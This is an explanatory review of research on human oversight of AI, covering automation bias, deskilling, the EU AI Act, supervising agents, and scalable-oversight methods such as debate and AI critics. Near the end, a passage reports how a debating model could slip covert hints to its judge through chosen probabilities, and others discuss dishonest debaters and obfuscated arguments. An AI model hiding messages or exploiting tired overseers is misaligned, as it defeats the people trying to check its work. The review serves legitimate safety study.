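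Another remedy is to have supervisors record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this to stop the machine's answer from influencing the person's. The method also leaves a record of how often the two disagree. But the person has to do the whole task, so the machine saves little work. Bainbridge cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions and checking the computer gave them more to do. Mitchell and colleagues also report early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. The method seems more practical for a few important decisions than for hundreds of routine ones.

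### Losing track of what is happening

Endsley and Kiris studied the out-of-the-loop problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. The program then failed, and they had to make the decisions themselves. The researchers measured situation awareness, which is how well people perceive and understand what is happening and can predict what will happen next.

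Low awareness was correlated with slower decisions after the failure, though this does not prove that the loss of awareness caused the delay. People who had more control over the automated task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. Their explanation suggests automating only part of the task as a remedy.

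Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested this with 30 students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate as many as possible before they arrived. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The researchers divided the work into four functions:

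- monitoring the screen
- thinking of options
- choosing one
- carrying it out

The experiment had ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automated, which differed in whether the student, the computer or both performed each function. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, and each time the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze three times and the student answered questions about the situation.

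Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out, and did worse when the computer also helped them think of options. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also by Endsley and Kaber, reports that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had taken over carrying out the task, the same kind of help that was most useful in normal operation.

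The failures were also unusually frequent. A student who has to take over three times in ten minutes can expect another failure soon, while a plant operator may go years without one. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports "somewhat mixed results" from other tests of partial automation. Designers therefore can't assume that leaving people part of the work will keep them ready to take over the rest.

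Endsley later described a wider "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As automation becomes more reliable, people become less aware of the situation and less able to take over. This does not necessarily make the whole system more dangerous. Let f be the share of cases in which the machine fails, and r the share of those failures that the person catches. The share of cases that end in an uncaught failure is

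f × (1 − r)

Suppose that a machine fails in 1% of cases and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures. One case in 1,000 then ends badly. A new machine fails in only 0.1% of cases, but its supervisor has less practice and catches only 40% of the failures, so 0.6 cases in 1,000 end badly. In this invented example, the new machine is ten times as reliable, but harm falls by only 40%. A company that assumed the supervisor would still catch 90% of failures would expect 0.1 bad cases in 1,000 and get six times as many.

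Takeovers in cars are an especially demanding case, because the driver may have only seconds to regain awareness.

### Losing the skill itself

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors lost skill after they began using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare their unaided work before and after the tool was introduced.

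In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a relative drop of about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier in that period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies including those with AI, and they may have been more tired or hurried. Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the tool's marks, a habit that could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

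Bainbridge's remedy of regular practice applies here, and Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend having people alternate between working with and without AI. But the Polish doctors were already doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so if AI did cause the decline, alternating was not enough to prevent it. Doctors might also need feedback on what they miss when they work unaided.

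### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Such systems include those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
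- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed new fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

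Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias. In Skitka's second experiment, telling people about the bias helped them resist false instructions but did not help them notice what the machine had missed. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately. Skitka found no benefit from a second person, but her pairs worked together and only one person in each pair pressed the buttons, so two independent checks might work better.

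*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to use it, control over their own state (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job well. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge. The other two depend more on how an employer organises the work.

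Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. The study is small and is mainly about how people experienced the work, but it suggests that an instruction to check every output can be hard to follow even for 20 minutes.

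Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a harmful or unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that official may take the blame instead of the people who chose or built the system. Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

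Considerable experimental evidence supports Green's claim about human ability. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because that would require knowing whether agencies would have rejected the same systems if the law had not offered human oversight as a safeguard. The AI Act requires risk management, accuracy and testing as well as human oversight, so a company can't make a defective system lawful just by assigning someone to watch it. A regulator could still accept a higher remaining risk because it expects the overseer to catch errors.

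Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than simply remove the human. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence. For Article 14, this would mean testing overseers on realistic cases that include machine errors and measuring how many they catch.

### Overseeing AI agents

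Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. When a coding agent reads files, changes a program and runs tests, its user may have to approve some of these actions, and so is also its supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the attention, judgement and expertise it requires.

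They did no experiment of their own and rely on several kinds of evidence. Users who face repeated requests for approval develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. People mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy. In an early study of essay writing, people who used a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions, though this does not show that they had lost any lasting ability.

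This evidence supports the claim that people often supervise agents badly. The idea that supervising agents makes people worse at it over time is an inference, largely from studies of people who use AI to write, make decisions or do other work. A direct test would measure how many agent errors people catch before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such test. The colonoscopy study is close in design, but it measured how well doctors found growths themselves, not how well they noticed the AI tool's mistakes.

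Mitchell and colleagues also infer that poor supervision could feed back into training. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired user who approves confident but shallow summaries will help train agents to produce more of them, even if the developers don't intend to weaken oversight. They present this as a potential loop and don't show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

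Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. These differences may make adaptation harder, but they don't mean it will fail. Users could learn which actions need attention, and software could reduce the number of approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, automating checks that need no judgement, and grouping related changes for review together.

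Another objection is that training will eventually align agents so well with human intentions that they need no supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on future progress. They add that training on users' preferences may not fix the problem if users prefer answers that make them less careful. They want developers to compare approvals with independent measures of how well people are supervising.

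One such measure is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the supervisor finds them. Employers could respond to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Employers could reduce that risk by telling supervisors after each test which errors were planted, so they don't count those errors against the agent.

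## The case for supervising systems that people cannot judge unaided

Planted errors show whether a supervisor is paying attention, but attention isn't enough if she can't recognise a real error. Someone who can't program, for example, could study faulty code for an hour and still miss the fault. Researchers on scalable oversight want to help supervisors in this position, who may include experts.

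### Too much to check, or too hard to check

The name "scalable oversight" covers two problems. Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that makes too many decisions for people to check, though each one is easy to judge. Bowman and colleagues were concerned with work that is too hard to check. Hiring more supervisors or checking a random sample would help with the robot, but not with a mathematical proof that none of the supervisors can follow.

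AI companies already have too much to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also estimated that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve a result under this definition without understanding it. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

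They expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people can't, development of that work stops until they can. This could work for code that people have no time to read, but not for code they couldn't understand even if they read it.

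### Finding a question that people can judge

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the aim of scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". This assumes that people who can't reliably judge a whole piece of work can judge some smaller or better-prepared question about it, and that the answer is a good guide to the whole. A reader can confirm that a quotation appears on page 212 of a report, but that check won't reveal a mistake on page 90. Each method therefore needs a way to direct the supervisor to the parts of the work where mistakes are.

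In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described how tasks become harder for people to supervise. People can show a machine how to do some tasks. They can't do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise a good result. With harder tasks, they can't tell whether the result is good until someone points out its flaws. That criticism may also be mistaken, and then they need someone to point out its flaws, and so on.

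### Splitting the work into parts

One method, iterated amplification, gives the supervisor a team of AI assistants. It is closely related to what *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls factored cognition, in which a person breaks a difficult task into manageable parts.

Suppose an inspector has to decide whether a 500-page safety report on a chemical plant is sound. She can't check it all herself, but she can give twenty copies of a model narrower questions, such as whether the pressure limits in chapter 4 match the valve ratings in chapter 9, and combine their answers. Developers then train a new model to give the answer she reached with this help. Next time, she can use twenty copies of the better model to take on a harder report. The method depends on her dividing the work the right way. If the plant is dangerous because of how two safe parts interact, each assistant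 may correctly find nothing wrong with its own part. Mistakes she misses also go into training the next model.

Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to reward models, which predict raters' preferences. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that successively better reward models help to train more capable systems. In the cycle Bowman and colleagues describe, people rate a model's work with help from an assistant that points out things to consider, and they train the assistant by rating its work in the same way. This is useful only if the assistant's work is easier to judge than the work it comments on.

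### A debate about a story the judge has not read

In a debate, two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a judge. Irving and colleagues based the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, because its opponent can attack any false statement.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes an example question about a science-fiction story that the judge had not read. The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. In one, they look for radioactive material, find none and have lunch. In the other, he teaches her all about isotopes as they walk.

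The debater for the first answer quoted passages in which Eddie says there must be uranium nearby and later gives up after a morning's search. The debater for the second quoted an explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive, and said Eddie gave it on the hike. A program compares each quotation with the story and marks the exact matches, so the judge knows which ones are real. It can't check whether a real quotation comes from the scene the debater names.

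The first debater replied that the explanation came at dinner, well after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. Neither answer puts her mother on the hike. The dispute had narrowed from two chapters to when one conversation took place, which a judge can settle from a few lines. Khan and colleagues note that a single advocate could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer. They also say that without the program that checks quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

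### What a limited judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to show how far this narrowing could go. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers in a long range. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but does not have time to count them all.

Here is a small version. Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. Bob knows that there are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses the half that he disputes. They then do the same with that half:

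| Range | Alice's total | Her claims for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of claims adds up to the total, then tests whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but a false total always requires a false claim about at least one half. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the first trillion numbers would need only about 40 rounds. If Alice's total were true, she could answer every challenge truthfully and win.

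The general result replaces the human judge with a program, H, that has to finish in a reasonable time. In a debate of two statements, Alice says x, Bob replies y, and H gives a verdict on the question q. Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes

which means that there is some statement x for which the verdict is yes whatever Bob replies. Each extra statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀), and lets the same judge settle harder questions:

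| Debate | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| None | P: a computer can find the answer in a reasonable time |
| One statement | NP: a computer can check a proposed answer in a reasonable time |
| As many statements as the question needs, within a reasonable limit | PSPACE: a computer can find the answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes |

"Reasonable" means that the time, memory or number of statements is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE includes very large counting problems and perfect play in Go when the number of moves is limited.

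Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and each had to name a digit in advance, the judge chose the right digit 88.9% of the time. The figure was 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change them, so the experiment did not test false statements.

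### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy, because real debaters and judges don't meet its conditions. It assumes, for example, that both debaters always find the best argument. In the original version, an honest debater might have to simulate another system for an exponential number of steps, which would take too long. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many.

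A debater may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Earlier researchers found that a debater with the wrong answer could make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent had no short reply. In the prime-counting example, Bob always knows which half is false. If he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess which half was false. A newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, avoids the problem under certain conditions, but AISI still lists testing it with people as future work.

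The theory also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues worried that no reply would change their minds. They suggested using several judges, training them, or leaving out questions that people judge badly. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a judge's mistakes can lead debaters to make many more of their own. In some cases, debaters who would make at most d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge will make a number that grows in proportion to d × k if the judge is wrong k times. In more ordinary forms of learning, the extra mistakes grow roughly in proportion to k. The proof concerns the worst cases, so debaters may make fewer mistakes in typical debates.

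Lechner and colleagues also point out that training may never find a winning argument, even when one exists. They describe problems that two opposed debaters can never learn to solve, but could learn with only a few mistakes if they worked together.

### People with an unreliable chatbot

The simplest form of AI help is a conversation with the model. Bowman and colleagues tested this with a design called sandwiching, proposed by Ajeya Cotra. The experimenters choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experimenters check those answers against the experts' judgments or a set of known answers. The participants are in the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any expert, except that someone can find their mistakes.

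One group answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, which was too short to read the story. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
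| People with the chatbot | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined vote of people with the chatbot | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the chatbot scored about ten points higher than the chatbot alone. They learned to ask it for specific facts instead of the final answer, to restart the conversation and see whether it gave the same reply, and to request quotations they could look up in the story. In this way they found smaller questions whose answers they could check, as scalable oversight requires.

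The chatbot also made participants more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and some accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a supervisor of a more capable system could not. Each of the two groups had five members, but the researchers left out the best member of each, who had done better alone than the chatbot and may have had little to gain from its help.

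### Debate with and without hidden information

Khan and colleagues tested debate on harder questions about similar stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Half the time, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer. These are the judges' scores with the most persuasive debaters and consultants:

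| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made consultants more persuasive. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, whereas a consultant with the wrong answer had no opponent. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference. The human judges' confidence was informative. They gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

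In these debates the judge lacked information that the debaters could quote. A future system might have the same information as its supervisor and reason about it better. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore tested judges, all of them language models, on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

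Debate was again better than consultancy, but on the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, it was hardly better than having the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 improved slightly as a judge, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear improvement, and the weakest judge did worse. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges did best when the researchers let them read it. Much of the benefit in Khan and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from finding the right passage rather than exposing bad reasoning.

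Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Judges tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, they noticed wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected a few more right ones. The models in both studies are now out of date, and neither study used debate to train a model, which was the original purpose of debate.

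### Models that criticise other models

A model can also help a supervisor by listing the faults in a piece of work. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this for computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew about at least one serious bug, a fluent critique that missed it was less likely to fool them.

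Other contractors from the same pool reviewed code without AI help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

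CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and its longer critiques contained more of these as well as more real bugs. Some contractors edited its drafts. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. McAleese and colleagues thought that some programmers could surely do better than the contractors. People had either inserted the bugs in the tests or already noticed them, so all of them were mistakes that a person could understand. A more capable system might make mistakes that its supervisor wouldn't understand even after a critic had pointed them out.

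### A wider gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the supervised system moves further ahead of its supervisor. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which also rank chess players. Under the usual formula, a player with a lead of 400 points should win about ten games out of eleven. These are the calculated chances that oversight succeeds with a gap of that size, in four games where a weaker model tries to supervise a stronger one:

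| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further with stronger systems. The figures already assume that developers close the gap in stages, with a trusted model supervising a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps make each check easier but add more checks that can fail. If each check worked 90% of the time, all five in a series would work only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gives the best chance. Debate did best, but it would still fail almost half the time. By these estimates, a developer would need to keep the gap much smaller or have other safeguards.

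### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to the cases in which Kenton and colleagues had found little benefit from debate, where the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. They used competitive programming and visual logic puzzles because a program can check the answers. One model proposed a solution, and a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it. Neither model was assigned a position to defend. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

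The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the first model defends its solution and there is no critic. They scored the judges on a 100-point scale, macro-F1, that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
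| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions, which training would otherwise have rewarded. On the programming tasks, a second advocate helped less than a critic, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

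In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. Without a critic, 67% to 82% of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts involved some independent checking. With one, only 16% to 31% did, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Some of Skitka's students may have relied on their aid in the same way.

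Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs, so a developer could get the same result with one critique. With only five pairs, though, the two conditions for success are still a hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the judges' verdicts or test human judges. They also chose problems whose answers a program can check, but people most need scalable oversight for problems without such answers, such as whether a plan for a scientific experiment is sound.

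### Honest arguments that can still mislead

A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a distorted view of something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win in several ways, and can choose the one that also serves another purpose. For example, a system might argue correctly that a medicine is safe while choosing true evidence that makes the manufacturer look unusually trustworthy. Its opponent can't refute the evidence because it is true.

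Holland and colleagues worked out how a debater could pass on hints in one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, in which the debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. If the true probability is 50% and the judge accepts anything from 49% to 51%, the debater can pass on a hint about an unrelated matter by choosing between 49% and 51%. Each hint carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

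They suggest that the opponent should also look for a consistent bias over several rounds, which leaves the debater less freedom but gives the judge more work. Their analysis measures how much extra information the debate contains, not whether it changes anyone's mind, so the practical danger is uncertain. But it shows that developers can't establish that a debate is safe just by counting correct verdicts.

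### Use at the leading laboratories

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using these protocols in production. The laboratories don't publish everything they do, so they may use some of the protocols privately. OpenAI's trial of CriticGPT on ChatGPT's training data came close, but it was a research study.

Some companies use automatic checks that resemble AI critics. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews and limits on what goes into the agents protect the code, and people deal only with exceptions. He said Anthropic was at that stage and moving towards the next, in which Claude starts most of the agents itself. This helps with the volume of code, but CriticGPT's developers tested a different arrangement, in which contractors read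 the critic's comments and removed the false ones. A person who deals only with exceptions never sees a fault that the automatic review has missed.

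## Whether a person and a machine together beat the better of the two

Adding a person to an automatic process takes time and money, and it can make the results worse because the person may overrule the machine when it is right. Researchers therefore can't assume complementarity, meaning that the two together beat the better of the two alone. To test for it, they have to measure the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same kind of cases.

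Many studies compare the team only with the person working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls an improvement over the person's own performance "human augmentation". A team can achieve it even if the person contributes nothing and copies every answer from a better machine.

### The most a team can gain by choosing

Let Ω be the share of cases in which only the person is right, R the share in which only the machine is right, and B the share in which both are right. Then:

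- the machine's accuracy is B + R
- the person's accuracy is B + Ω
- the accuracy of perfect selection, which picks a right answer whenever there is one, is B + R + Ω

Perfect selection beats the machine by Ω and the person by R, which gives the limit already met in the mammogram example:

gain = min(Ω, R)

Here is an invented example with 100 cases:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
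| Machine right | 60 | 20 |
| Machine wrong | 10 | 10 |

The machine gets 80 cases right and the person 70. Perfect selection gets 90, ten more than the machine.

A real selector doesn't know who is right. Suppose it picks the person's answer in 60% of the ten cases where only the person is right, and in 40% of the twenty where only the machine is right. Compared with using the machine alone, it gains six right answers and loses eight, so it scores 78 instead of 80. This is still better than a coin toss, which would score 75 on average. It also beats the person by eight points, so a study that never measured the machine alone would report a success.

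Let u be the share of useful cases (only the person is right) in which the selector picks the person, and v the share of harmful cases (only the machine is right) in which it does so. The team beats the machine only if

u × Ω > v × R

In the example, R is twice Ω, so u has to be more than twice v. A selector that kept u at 60% but reduced v to 20% would score 82.

R minus Ω always equals the machine's accuracy minus the person's. As the machine's lead grows, the harmful cases outnumber the useful ones by a wider margin, and the selector has to be more careful.

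### Why different mistakes matter more than equal skill

The two accuracies alone don't determine how much a team can gain. A machine that is right on 80 cases and a person who is right on 70 could overlap in many ways:

| Overlap of mistakes | Only person right | Only machine right | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is wrong whenever the machine is | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| The example above | 10 | 20 | 90 |
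| Mistakes are independent | 14 | 24 | 94 |
| They are never both wrong | 20 | 30 | 100 |

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied this overlap using 4,800 distorted photographs of things such as cars, bears and ovens. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people and had five image-recognition networks classify the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence levels of two people, two networks, or one of each.

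In their model, combining two equally skilled classifiers multiplies the ability of one to pick out the right label by

√(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between their judgements. These are approximately the correlations they found, with the multipliers that follow:

| Pair | Correlation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Person and machine | 0.33 | 1.23 |
| Two people | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Two machines | 0.71 | 1.08 |

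A second network adds little because it tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. Adding a person to a network can therefore help more than adding another network, even if the person is less accurate. Similarly, a person can gain more from working with a network than with a second person. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer language models. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies.

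Steyvers and colleagues found that a person paired with a machine beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines only when the difference in accuracy between person and machine fell within a fairly narrow range. They calculated that the range would be wider, but still limited, if people's and machines' judgements were uncorrelated. Confidence also helped. On the most distorted photographs, combining only the labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both sides' confidence and correcting for their habitual mistakes raised this to 74.8%.

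In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) explain that people and machines may make different mistakes because they have different information or different abilities to use the same information. In one experiment, an AI model estimated house prices from a table of data, while people saw its estimate and a photograph of the house. In another, people and AI models of differing ability classified images. Both kinds of difference increased the possible gain from working together and the gain that teams achieved. A hospital could apply this by having its doctors concentrate on information the program doesn't have, such as the patient's history.

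In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment and Wilder and colleagues' tests, people never saw the machine's answers. People who do see them may make more of the same mistakes as the machine.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different kinds of task, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between participants. A g of 0.5 means the team did better by half a standard deviation.

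| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve deciding | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were stronger | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was stronger | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came from tasks in which participants chose among fixed options, such as diagnosing a patient or spotting a faked video. On open-ended tasks, such as writing text or making images, the team did better on average than the better of the two alone, but the gain was not statistically significant, as only 34 of the results were for such tasks. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

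Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally. For example, a person can supply the idea for a picture while the machine fills in routine detail. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision. The person then usually chose between the two answers, since people had the final say in more than 95% of the systems.

This may explain why it mattered who was stronger. One set of experiments in the review used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for different tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers in two of them:

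| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Part of the difference arises because the review task had more harmful cases than useful ones and the bird task had fewer, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's in both tasks, a selector good enough to score 90% on the birds would have scored at least 76% on the reviews. People scored 69%, so they were probably also worse at choosing in the review task.

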